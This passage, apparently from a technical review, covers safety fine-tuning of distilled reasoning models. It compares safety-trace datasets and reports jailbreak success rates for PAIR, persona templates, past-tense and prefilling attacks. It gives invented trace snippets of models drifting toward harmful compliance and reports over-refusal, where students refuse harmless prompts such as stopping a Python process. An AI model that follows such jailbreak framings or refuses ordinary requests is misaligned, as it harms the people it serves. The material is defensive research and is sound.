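Most builders would try the default set first, since it only requires collecting R1's responses and keeping the safe ones. It helped with direct requests, but it lowered PAIR's attack success rate only from 66% to 54% on the 7B student and from 92% to 90% on Qwen3-14B.

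All these responses had passed the guard model. Zhang, Loye and colleagues read the traces to find out what was wrong with the responses, and identified five risky patterns. The examples below are made up and use a prompt that asks the model to play a retired burglar and explain how to get into a neighbour's house.

| Pattern | What happens in the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The model never mentions the harm | The user wants a burglar's monologue. I'll make it realistic and build some tension. |
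| Strong vacillation | The model hesitates over the harmful request itself | This could help a real burglar. But it's for a story, so maybe I can give the real method. |
| Weak vacillation | The model rejects the harmful request but plans to go along with the framing | I won't explain how to get in. I can still reply in the burglar's voice, as the user asked. |
| Harmful additions | The model includes useful details while discussing the danger | Burglars usually do this with a certain tool, on a certain type of lock. That's why I should be careful. |
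| Inconsistency | The trace and the answer disagree | The trace ends in a decision to refuse, and the answer begins with the first step. |

The researchers gave these definitions to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and had it label the responses before and after filtering. Most of the patterns became much rarer, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 0.33 to 0.66.

A filter can't add bad examples, so the share rose because other responses failed more often. The two figures also indicate by how much:

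$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{weak vacillation})}{P(\text{pass})}=\frac{0.66}{0.33}=2$$

Responses with weak vacillation passed the filter at twice the average rate, and at about four times the rate of responses without it. Since no group can pass more than 100% of the time, the filter must have rejected at least half of all responses. Traces of this kind contain nothing harmful, so ReasoningShield wasn't malfunctioning when it passed them. The fault is often a single sentence about keeping a persona, in the middle of a sound refusal. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) makes a related point, that one safety score for a whole stretch of reasoning may miss a local problem inside it.

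To test whether weak vacillation mattered, Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B student on three sets of 250 filtered examples. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not lower the attack success rate. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%. The sets were the same size, so quantity doesn't explain the drop. Prompt templates with elaborate personas probably cause more weak vacillation, so removing examples that contain it also changes the mix of templates, which may explain some of the drop.

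The researchers attribute this to the student learning to comply partially. In one of their training examples, the template calls for two replies, one of them from a hacker character with no morals. R1 rejects the request in its trace, then plans how to keep both characters in role without revealing anything. R1 may be able to do this, but a 7B student that copies the plan can easily play the characters and fail to withhold the information.

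The definition of weak vacillation is broad, though. It covers a refusal in the persona's voice, a refusal in the format the user asked for, and a harmless version of the requested story. Many people would consider the harmless story a good response, and the policies behind STAR-1 allow the teacher to give a safe version of an answer. Removing all weak vacillation makes the student harder to trick, but it also removes some harmless help.

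Filtering out every flawed response would also require generating far more data. Only 6.6% of the 4,000 responses, or about 264, had none of the five patterns, so collecting 1,000 clean examples would take around 15,000 responses. The researchers changed the instruction to the teacher instead.

### A stricter instruction for the teacher

RealSafe-R1's instruction addresses the lack of safety awareness but doesn't specifically address vacillation or inconsistency. The improved instruction has R1 assess the risks first and keep harmful information out of the whole response. If the request breaks the rules, R1 must refuse immediately in both the trace and the answer, without considering other ways to fulfil the request, even when the prompt presents it as fiction. R1 must also ignore any attempt to reframe the request. If the trace calls for a refusal, the answer must begin with "Sorry", which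 helps keep the two consistent. If a request poses no clear risk, R1 answers as usual.

The table gives the attack success rate averaged over direct requests, the persuasion attack and PAIR.

| Training data | 7B student | 8B student | 32B student | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Default | 38.0% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| RealSafe | 14.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
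| Improved | 6.7% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Short | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Template | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Empty | 63.3% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 1.3% |

Each percentage comes from 150 responses, so a difference of two or three points between two cells means little. The improved instruction's advantage over RealSafe's is more convincing because it appears in all four models. In total, 34 of 600 attacks succeeded with the improved set and 69 of 600 with the RealSafe set.

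In some of the remaining failures, the answer is unsafe even though the trace is safe. In one published example, the student trained on improved responses is asked for a plan to steal a valuable object. It rejects the request in the trace and apologises in the answer, but then gives the plan anyway.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested the released 7B versions of STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. The STAR-1 model refused every direct request, but PAIR succeeded against it 42% of the time, compared with 12% for the model trained on the improved set. STAR-1 and the improved set each have about a thousand safety examples. PAIR succeeded 8% of the time against the RealSafe-R1 model, which was trained on 15,000 examples. These comparisons mix the effect of the traces with that of the prompts, because all of the improved set's harmful prompts are jailbreak templates. But they suggest that training on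 carefully filtered traces that cite written rules isn't enough to make a model resist an attacker who keeps rewording a request.

### Short traces and checklists

The short and template traces were less than half as long as the improved ones and worked about as well. Averaged over the four models, the attack success rate was 5.7% for improved traces, 6.8% for short ones and 4.2% for templates. The only large difference among the three was on Qwen3-14B, where 19 of 150 attacks succeeded with short traces and 4 with templates.

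The improved and short traces differ in teacher as well as length, because R1 wrote the improved traces and GPT-4o wrote the short ones. For the 7B student, the rate rose from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short traces instead, and from 6.7% to 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the improved ones. The teacher therefore mattered more than trace length.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared the three kinds of trace for a prompt asking how to make a poison, to see why so little text was enough. All three identify what the user wants, check it against some standard and decide to refuse. In the improved trace, R1 also discusses whether the user is only curious, the playful tone and a hypothetical reading, but still refuses. The researchers found that these extra considerations rarely changed the outcome, and they argue that a longer trace gives an attacker more to exploit.

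This is good evidence that long traces are unnecessary for plainly harmful requests. But refusing is the right answer to all 50 test requests, so the test can't show whether long traces help a student model with harder cases.

The published failures suggest where short traces might fail. In one attack, the user asked how a criminal would break into a company's network, supposedly for education. The student model trained on templates went through the categories, noted the sensitive information, accepted the user's stated purpose and gave an overview of the steps. In another, the user asked for a film scene about sabotaging a city's transport, and the student model trained on short traces never assessed the risk.

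### Refusals with no reasoning

The empty traces did not change the 7B student's average and only partly helped the 8B and 32B students. This is surprising at first, because Jiang and colleagues made the same students almost perfectly safe with ZeroThink, a method that forces an empty trace.

ZeroThink inserts the empty trace, while a student trained on empty traces has to generate it. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that these students wrote an empty trace and refused when they identified a request as harmful. When they missed the harm, they wrote an ordinary trace and could then comply. The training had taught them to refuse prompts they already recognised as harmful, but not to examine the others.

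The composition of the training set may also have contributed. The 1,000 refusals with empty traces contain about 17,000 tokens, while the 100 harmless examples contain about 143,000. If the loss weights every token equally, refusals make up only 11% of the training signal, compared with 74% in the improved set.

On Qwen3-14B, however, the same data produced the lowest attack success rate in the table. This model differs from the three R1-distilled students in at least two relevant ways. It already had a mode for answering without a trace, and Yan and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen3 model seemed to treat an empty thinking block as a cue to refuse. Its attack success rate on direct requests was also only 4% before the training, compared with 36% to 60% for the other three, so the new examples only had to extend its refusals to disguised requests.

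One model isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. But the result counts against the researchers' conclusion that some reasoning is essential for safe decisions. Whether a student needs it seems to depend on what the student could already do. Empty traces were still a poor choice for Qwen3-14B, because its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with STAR-1. They deleted the reasoning from all 1,000 examples, kept R1's answers, and trained both R1-distilled students and instruct models on the original and stripped versions. The table gives safety rates averaged over their four tests.

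| Model | Before training | Full STAR-1 | STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Deleting the reasoning lowered the scores of the 1.5B, 7B and 8B students by 36.2, 14.1 and 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to model size. That is plausible for the difference between the 1.5B and 7B students, but the 7B and 8B students are almost the same size and come from different model families, so family is a better explanation for the difference between those two.

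The 7B student trained without reasoning gained 34 points, whereas the one trained on empty traces gained nothing. The STAR-1 answers vary and explain the refusal, so the student had more to learn from than one repeated sentence. The tests were also easier. That student responded safely to 88.8% of StrongREJECT prompts but only 66.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

The instruct models did better without the reasoning, by as much as 6.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style disrupted the safety behavior these models already had. The two halves of the table support matching safety examples to the form of the student's usual responses, with traces for a reasoning model and only answers for an ordinary chat model. However, the safety rates don't show how many harmless requests each version refused, so some of the instruct models' gain could come from refusing more requests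 in general.

### A one-sentence assessment

If a short trace is enough, the next thing to decide is which parts of it are needed. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that R1-distilled students can usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when asked. Adding an instruction to make this judgement before responding lowered the 7B student's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%, with no training. The researchers then built 1,000 examples to make the judgement a habit. Each trace has three steps:

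1. Problem understanding: the first sentence of an ordinary reasoning trace, which usually restates the request.
2. Harmfulness assessment: one sentence by GPT-4o on whether the request is harmful and why.
3. Solution reasoning: for a harmful request, a fixed sentence saying that it needs no further consideration. For a harmless one, a normal trace followed by a full answer.

Of the 1,000 examples, the 900 harmful ones end with the trace and include no refusal, so the student has to write its own. Leaving out the refusals brings the average down to 171 tokens per example, compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain.

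On three sets of harmful requests, the 7B student complied 17.1% of the time after training on R1-ACT and 22.3% after training on STAR-1. For the 8B student, the rates were 9.8% and 17.5%. Most of the advantage came from jailbreak prompts. Both 7B students complied with 6.7% of StrongREJECT requests, but on WildJailbreak the rate was 31.6% with R1-ACT and 51.2% with STAR-1. R1-ACT takes its harmful prompts from SafeChain, which took them from WildJailbreak, so the R1-ACT student had already trained on prompts in this style.

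The same group's *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a revised version, ALTTRAIN, and explains why recognising harm is not enough. When the researchers prompted a small s1 model to judge requests first, it called a request for a sexist email about a colleague unethical, then wrote the email anyway because the user had asked for it. ALTTRAIN therefore makes the last step depend explicitly on the assessment, so the student refuses at once if the request is harmful and otherwise solves the problem.

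The researchers also removed each step in turn. They averaged harmful compliance over six tests, including PAIR, and reasoning scores over three mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Trace | Harmful compliance, 7B | Harmful compliance, 8B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 14.3% | 4.8% | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| No problem understanding | 1.7% | 1.6% | 70.5% | 56.3% |
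| No harmfulness assessment | 31.5% | 15.6% | 71.5% | 59.4% |
| No final step | 8.5% | 4.1% | 64.7% | 59.3% |
| Final sentence reworded | 12.5% | 5.6% | 68.3% | 59.9% |

The assessment is clearly important, since removing it at least doubled compliance in both students. The evidence for the other two steps is weaker, although the paper calls all three essential. Both students were safer without the opening restatement. The restatement is supposed to help reasoning, but only the 8B student's reasoning average fell without it, by 3.5 points, while the 7B student's rose by one. That average covers four tests, including AIME, where a single answer moves it by 0.8 points.

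The assessment's content may matter less than its presence. The researchers also trained on refusals whose only reasoning was a fixed statement that the model should not answer. This was about as effective on harmful prompts as training on reasons specific to each request. Five R1-distilled students complied with 6.7% to 11.5% of harmful requests after training on the fixed statement, compared with 3.7% to 14.3% for ALTTRAIN.

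The better argument for giving a reason is that it can protect performance on other tasks. In R1-ACT's experiments, training on refusals without the three-step structure lowered the 7B student's reasoning average from 72.6% to 55.8%, while adding the structure kept it at 69.8%. This protection doesn't hold under every training method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw large losses with R1-ACT's data too, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Results also differ for the improved traces. In and colleagues found that students trained on them struggled to keep their reasoning ability, whereas Zhang, Loye and colleagues measured no loss in the 7B student and a loss of about five points in the 8B one.

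### An eight-token opening

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cuts the text down further, to the sentence "Let's think about safety first". The student learns to begin its trace with these eight tokens when a prompt is harmful. The training example stops there, with the trace still open, so the student writes all the reasoning in its own way. By the definition used here, this isn't a safety trace, because the example contains no weighing of considerations.

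Training DeepSeek's 8B student took a minute and a half. The student's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3 to 0, and PAIR's success rate against it fell from 95.0% to 26.3%. For an 8B student trained on SafeChain, the StrongREJECT score was 17.3 and PAIR's success rate was 91.3%. Inserting the sentence at the start of every trace, without any training, lowered the StrongREJECT score to 9.8. The sentence seems to prompt a judgement that the student could already make, which fits the evidence from R1-ACT.

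In another experiment, the researchers put a safety reminder at the end of the trace instead of the beginning, and the 7B and 8B students scored 30.4 and 18.1 points worse on StrongREJECT. Yamaguchi and colleagues had also found that the first sentence of a trace often determines whether a student refuses. The assessment of harm should therefore come early.

The other experiment changed the wording. The table gives results for the 8B student.

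| Opening sentence | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.2% | 90.4% |
| A neutral call to think about safety | 7.7% | 84.0% |
| A statement that the request is harmful | 2.7% | 47.6% |
| A statement that the model can't answer for safety reasons | 2.0% | 75.8% |

The two verdicts made the student safer but also appeared where they didn't belong. The student called a currency conversion problem harmful and refused to solve it. A misplaced neutral opening does less damage because the student can still solve the problem. R1-ACT uses almost the same verdict but harmed mathematics performance far less, so the wording can't be the whole cause. Its verdict follows a restatement of the request, and its training method was also different.

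### The case for longer deliberation

These results support using short traces, and so does research on what models do with long ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four reasoning models, none of them R1-distilled. A simple classifier reading a model's internal state at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%.

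They also cut traces off after a fifth of their length and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The measure equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Its average was below 0.2 for every model, while answers decided by coin flips would average 0.875. Later text rarely changed the outcome, even when the model appeared to reverse its decision. About 74% of these apparent reversals came when the answer was already at least 95% settled one way or the other.

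So a trace can be long without containing much deliberation, and a student model that imitates it may learn only the appearance of deliberation. Ri and colleagues found that existing safety training mostly pushed models towards over-refusal and did not make their deliberation more meaningful. But their study describes current models and doesn't establish that a model could never benefit from thinking longer about a hard request. Many of the early decisions they detected may also have been easy ones.

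Cutting the trace short at test time gives a similar result. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that R1-distilled students complied with fewer StrongREJECT requests as the limit on their traces fell from 1,024 tokens to a handful. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate stayed high until the traces were almost gone. These students weren't trained on safety traces, so the result reflects their ordinary problem-solving and doesn't apply directly to reasoning about harm.

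Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, argue that complex attacks require more safety reasoning. They model a prompt as the average of one harmful idea, c₀, and k harmless ones that surround it:

$$x_0=\frac{1}{k+1}(c_0+c_1+\dots+c_k)$$

The more harmless material an attacker adds, the smaller the harmful idea's share of the prompt. In a simplified model of how a transformer learns from its context, the number of safety statements in the trace provably must grow at least in proportion to k for the transformer to refuse. The proof depends heavily on this simplification, but the intuition is reasonable.

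They also measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concerned safety, on jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity | Average tokens in trace | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when the attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Indirect request, such as role-play | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
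| Complex task, such as code or a cipher | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

Refusals contained a higher share of safety reasoning at every level. But the decision to comply or refuse could easily affect the share, rather than the reverse, because a model that decides to comply spends the rest of the trace on the task, whatever caused the decision. Wei and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward safety reasoning that fits the difficulty of the prompt. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 68.7% to 5.6% for an R1-distilled model. The same training also rewarded refusals directly, so the drop can't be attributed to the length of the reasoning alone. The reward also discourages long safety reasoning about simple prompts, so it doesn't favour length in itself.

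A longer trace is most justified when a request's meaning isn't obvious. In OpenAI's example of deliberative alignment, the model had to decode a message before it could see that the user wanted to avoid the police. R1-ACT's 7B student, which gives a quick verdict, accepted a question about making chlorine gas "purely for educational purposes" and refused to explain how to kill a Python process. A few more sentences about what the user was asking for might have corrected both mistakes, but more text about policy might not have. A student trained on STAR-1's longer traces refused to say where to buy something to weed a garden, while R1-ACT's student answered.

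A builder should therefore write traces in which the model works out what an unclear request means and, once that is clear, decides briefly whether to refuse. For a plainly harmful prompt, the model can restate the request, explain in a sentence or two why it is harmful, and stop. For an encoded, indirect or borderline prompt, the trace needs enough reasoning to identify the actual request. In both cases, the builder should cut any passage in which the model decides to refuse and then negotiates over the persona, the story or the format.

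## How many safety traces are needed and when to add them

Published figures for how many safety traces a student needs range from 10 to 40,000. The best-supported figure for an R1-distilled student is about 1,000 carefully filtered traces. As few as 10 or 50 traces have restored refusals in reasoning models made from instruct models, but those models had already learned to refuse before their reasoning training.

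Research on ordinary chat models had already suggested that a small share of safety data can have a large effect. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training set, made instruction-following Llama models substantially safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with 1,000 refusals among 21,000 examples. The resulting 7B and 8B models refused over 90% of toxic prompts, and the 1.5B model refused 75%. These models learned to give short answers without reasoning traces, so the results are only a starting point for work on reasoning models.

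The table lists the main experiments on reasoning models. The tests and judges differ between rows, so percentages can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Student | Safety examples | When added | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 10 or 1,000 from STAR-1 | After reasoning training | StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak | Safety rate: 38.3% before, 98.2% with 10, 98.4% with 1,000 |
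| Yong and Bach | s1.1-7B | 50 from STAR-1 | Mixed with 1,000 reasoning examples | StrongREJECT | Attack success rate: 80.2% without them, 4.9% with them |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | After reasoning training | AdvBench requests, direct and under two attacks | Attack success rate much lower with 1,000 than with 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | 1,000 or 40,000 from SafeChain, or 1,000 from STAR-1 | After reasoning training | StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildChat, WildJailbreak | Safety rate: 45.4% before, 67.1% and 70.6% with SafeChain, 93.3% with STAR-1 |
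| In and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | 1,000 or 40,000 from SafeChain | After reasoning training | StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak | Compliance: 79.1% before, 70.6% with 1,000, 70.0% with 40,000 |
| Tomar and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | 1,000 (random) or 13,604 from UnsafeChain | After reasoning training | WildJailbreak | Safety rate: 60.8% before, 61.6% with 1,000, 74.8% with 13,604 |

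### What ten examples can do

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B separately on ten examples each from STAR-1, R1-ACT and DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal is a dataset by Huang and colleagues in which every harmful prompt gets the same short thought and a refusal.

| Training data | Examples | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% |
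| DirectRefusal | 10 | 87.9% | 85.6% | 5.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 3.1% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 75.4% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Ten examples produced most of the gain on StrongREJECT in every case. On BeaverTails, the students trained on the full STAR-1 and R1-ACT sets gave more harmful answers than those trained on ten examples. This is probably because the ten-example students refused almost anything that looked risky, including between 48% and 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Ten examples are therefore enough to make this model refuse, but the high safety rates don't show that it can tell which requests it should refuse.

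With only ten examples, the result may also depend on which ones the researchers draw. Xie and colleagues give one result per dataset. Repeating the experiment with twenty different sets of ten would require very few resources and would show how much the result varies with the draw.

### Counting examples is not enough

The number of examples leaves out how hard the student trains on them. If N is the number of examples, E the number of passes over them and B the number in each batch, the student's weights change about

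$$\frac{N\,E}{B}$$

times. Wang and colleagues made five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 128, which is about 40 updates. In and colleagues made 15 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 16, or about 940. The size of each update matters too. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried several learning rates and found that their lowest left the attack success rate much higher than the best one did, while rates above the best also made the student less safe.

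If both students made the same number of passes over their data, the one trained on 100 examples received a tenth as many updates as the one trained on 1,000, so part of its higher attack success rate may come from too little training.

The training method can matter more than the number of examples. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the model, and the average safety rate did not change from 38.3%. Under the same settings, it rose to 98.7% when the student had first reworded the examples in its own style. The paper doesn't explain why the original examples had no effect, and QLoRA worked well for In and colleagues with R1-ACT's data. Anyone who trains this way and sees no improvement should check the training set-up before collecting more data.

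A small number of prompts can also involve a large amount of training. Latif and colleagues made a 3B reasoning model safer with only 30 prompts and no supervised fine-tuning. At every step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had a judge score the copies' responses, and moved the weights towards the better copies. This produced a great many scored responses, so the 30 prompts aren't comparable with 30 safety traces.

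### Why 40,000 examples did little better than 1,000

Going from 1,000 SafeChain examples to 40,000 raised the 7B student's average safety rate by 3.5 points, although its StrongREJECT score fell from 66.8% to 64.9%. The 1.5B student's average rose by 5.2 points, but nearly all of this came from the 100 prompts in JailbreakBench, where its score rose from 43% to 63%. When In and colleagues made the same comparison on four students with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, average compliance never differed by more than 1.4 points.

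The best explanation is that imitation makes a student behave more like its teacher, and SafeChain's teacher was often unsafe. A thousand examples seem to be enough to learn the teacher's behavior, and the other 39,000 repeat it. STAR-1's traces show different behavior, which is why training on 1,000 of them worked so much better.

Careful selection can also reduce the number of examples needed from the same source. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reported that 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples, chosen by its own selection method, made reasoning models about as safe as all 40,000 did. Selection by a language model needed 5,616 examples for a similar result, and rule-based selection needed 21,566.

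These small sets still take a lot of work to produce. The 700 examples came from a pool of 40,000, and STAR-1's 1,000 came from a pool about as large. A builder who wants 1,000 safety traces should expect to generate many times that number.

### Jailbreak prompts need different examples

Yong and Bach tested their 50-example mix against direct requests and several attacks. The past-tense attack rewrites the request as a question about how people used to do something. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response. The adaptive attack uses a prompt template tuned to get past refusals. Yong and Bach repeated the experiment with a Llama 8B model trained on the same reasoning data. The table gives attack success rates.

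| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety traces | Llama 8B | With 50 safety traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, direct | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| With adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| With past-tense attack | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| With prefilling attack | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Fifty traces helped against every attack, but on s1.1-7B the attacks still succeeded about three to four times as often as direct requests. Using all of STAR-1 instead made little difference. The Llama model's attack success rate was 7.8% on StrongREJECT, a change of one response out of 313, and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach conclude that the training data needs adversarial prompts, since more plain requests add so little. They also cite RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that lowers the WildJailbreak rate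 to 11.3%. It makes the model continue from deliberately flawed reasoning so that it practices recovering.

Other experiments support this conclusion. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested 32-billion-parameter students with the PAIR attack on 50 requests. The attack succeeded 46% of the time against the STAR-1 student and 8% against a student trained on 1,000 of the group's improved traces, all written for jailbreak prompts. It succeeded 12% of the time against the RealSafe-R1 student, which was trained on 15,000 examples that include jailbreak prompts. The gap between 8% and 12% is only two responses, so the extra 14,000 examples made no measurable difference here.

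Quantity mattered in UnsafeChain, which takes most of its prompts from WildJailbreak. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, students trained on the full set outscored those trained on a random 1,000 examples from it by 27.6 points at 1.5B, 13.2 at 7B and 11.6 at 8B. On JailbreakBench, which supplied no training prompts, the 7B student did no better with the full set and the 8B student gained 3.7 points. A large collection of jailbreak prompts therefore seems to help mostly against jailbreaks in the same style. The smaller set also meant less training, which may account for some of the difference.

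### Does safety training only activate what the model knows?

In and colleagues argue that so few examples can work because a student model already has the knowledge to recognize harmful requests but doesn't use it while reasoning, and safety training activates it. They borrow the idea from psychology, where a person's knowledge may not affect what they do until something brings it to mind. Xie and colleagues take their ten-example result as support for this explanation.

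There is good evidence that students have some of this knowledge. In and colleagues found that R1-distilled students separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as instruct models did. They also compared training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples with their own instruction, which tells the model to judge each request first. The table gives compliance averaged over StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

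| | 7B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.2% | 82.7% |
| SafeChain training | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Instruction only | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| SafeChain training and instruction | 44.7% | 37.2% |

An instruction can't teach a model what is harmful, so the model must already have had that knowledge. R1-ACT's data is further evidence of this, because students trained on it refuse harmful requests even though its harmful examples contain no refusals.

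Further support comes from ordinary chat models. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged the safety of three instruct models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful examples. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single refusal, which an algorithm had chosen from 256 candidates. The table gives the share of malicious instructions that drew a harmful response.

| Model | Originally | After harmful training | After one refusal |
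|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Each model ended slightly below its own starting level, with Mistral at 16% and Llama at zero. Given this pattern, the one example seems more likely to have restored refusal behavior that each model already had than to have taught it from nothing.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain this with the gradient, the matrix G that gives the direction in which a safety example pushes the weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

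$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pair of vectors u_i and v_i is a direction of change, and σ_i is its strength. For safety examples, a few of the σ_i are much larger than the rest, so nearly all the change happens along a few directions. One example can therefore change the weights in much the same way as hundreds. The main directions are also almost the reverse of those from harmful training, so the change undoes the damage. Nobody has shown that reasoning training damages refusals along the same few directions.

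Some predictions of the activation hypothesis already look doubtful. If training made a student act on its judgement of harm, the student should refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. But students trained on ten examples refused about half or more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Ten examples seem to activate refusal that is only loosely connected to the student's judgement of harm. XSTest's prompts are meant to be confusing, though, so a student could fail on them and still judge ordinary requests well.

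If the traces serve only as a trigger, their quality also shouldn't matter much, yet it mattered a great deal in SafeChain and STAR-1. In et al. reply that SafeChain fails because its traces don't trigger the knowledge. That may be true, but a hypothesis that can explain both success and failure afterwards needs to predict which examples will work.

A better test would leave one type of harm, such as fraud, out of the safety traces and check whether the student refuses fraud as reliably as everything else. If it refused only the types it had seen, it would be learning new rules. Another test would compare students with and without earlier safety training. Most of the evidence that tiny sets are enough comes from models with that training, which most R1-distilled students never had. These students may know about harm from pretraining but have much less of a habit of refusing to restore. Zhang,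 Loye and colleagues saw one such student improve between 100 and 1,000 examples, which hints that this group needs more.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a student can only activate knowledge it already has. R1-ACT's student classified a request for chlorine gas as harmless because the user called it educational. Examples of that trick might help, but a stronger reminder to consider harm probably wouldn't.

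### Mixing safety traces in or adding them afterwards

Yong and Bach mixed their 50 safety traces into the reasoning data and trained Qwen's 7B instruct model on both together. Most other groups add a separate stage of safety training to a finished reasoning model. Yong and Bach stress that mixing needed far fewer examples than the 1,000 Wang and colleagues used in a separate stage.

Xie and colleagues' later result casts doubt on mixing as the reason. Starting from the same reasoning model, they trained on ten STAR-1 examples in a separate stage, which left only 1.9% of StrongREJECT responses unsafe, compared with 4.9% for Yong and Bach's 50-example mix. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different judges. Yong and Bach's judge, GPT-5, counted an answer as harmful if it had even one useful detail, and it rated 80.2% of the original model's answers harmful,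 while Xie and colleagues' judge rated 62.0% unsafe. Still, the results give no reason to think that a separate stage needs more examples. Settling the question would require training one model on the same traces both ways and using one judge.

Until then, the choice should depend on practical considerations. Mixing requires the original reasoning data and a full training run, so it suits someone distilling a student from scratch. The student trains on mathematics and refusals together, so it is less likely to lose one while learning the other. A separate stage is quick and requires only the finished model, but it can damage reasoning if the training is too aggressive.

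Whichever training comes last has an advantage, because later training can undo earlier safety. Latif and colleagues tested the OLMo 3 models at successive training stages and found that the share of unsafe answers rose in both the chat and reasoning versions after preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two responses. A builder who plans more training after the safety traces should repeat the safety tests at the end.

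### Scaling up to 800,000 examples

In Yong and Bach's mix, 50 of the 1,050 examples were safety traces:

$$\frac{50}{50+1000}=4.8\%$$

The experiment used only one amount of reasoning data, so it can't show whether what mattered was the number of safety traces or their 4.8% share of the mix. A larger mix would need proportionally more safety traces if the share matters, but might not need any more if the number does.

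| Reasoning examples | Safety traces needed if the share matters | Share if 50 traces are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 800,000 | 40,000 | 0.006% |

For a mix the size of DeepSeek's, the answers differ by a factor of 800. Fifty traces would probably be too few, because with 64 examples per update, only about one update in 250 would include a safety trace. All the others would train the model to solve whatever the user asks. In the small mix, an average update would include three safety traces.

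Forty thousand safety traces could be more than necessary, since the SafeChain results show that extra examples of the same lesson can add little. It would also be hard to collect that many at STAR-1's standard. Only about 6% of Wang and colleagues' responses got perfect scores, so 40,000 would take roughly 690,000 distinct prompts, more than the researchers had before removing duplicates.

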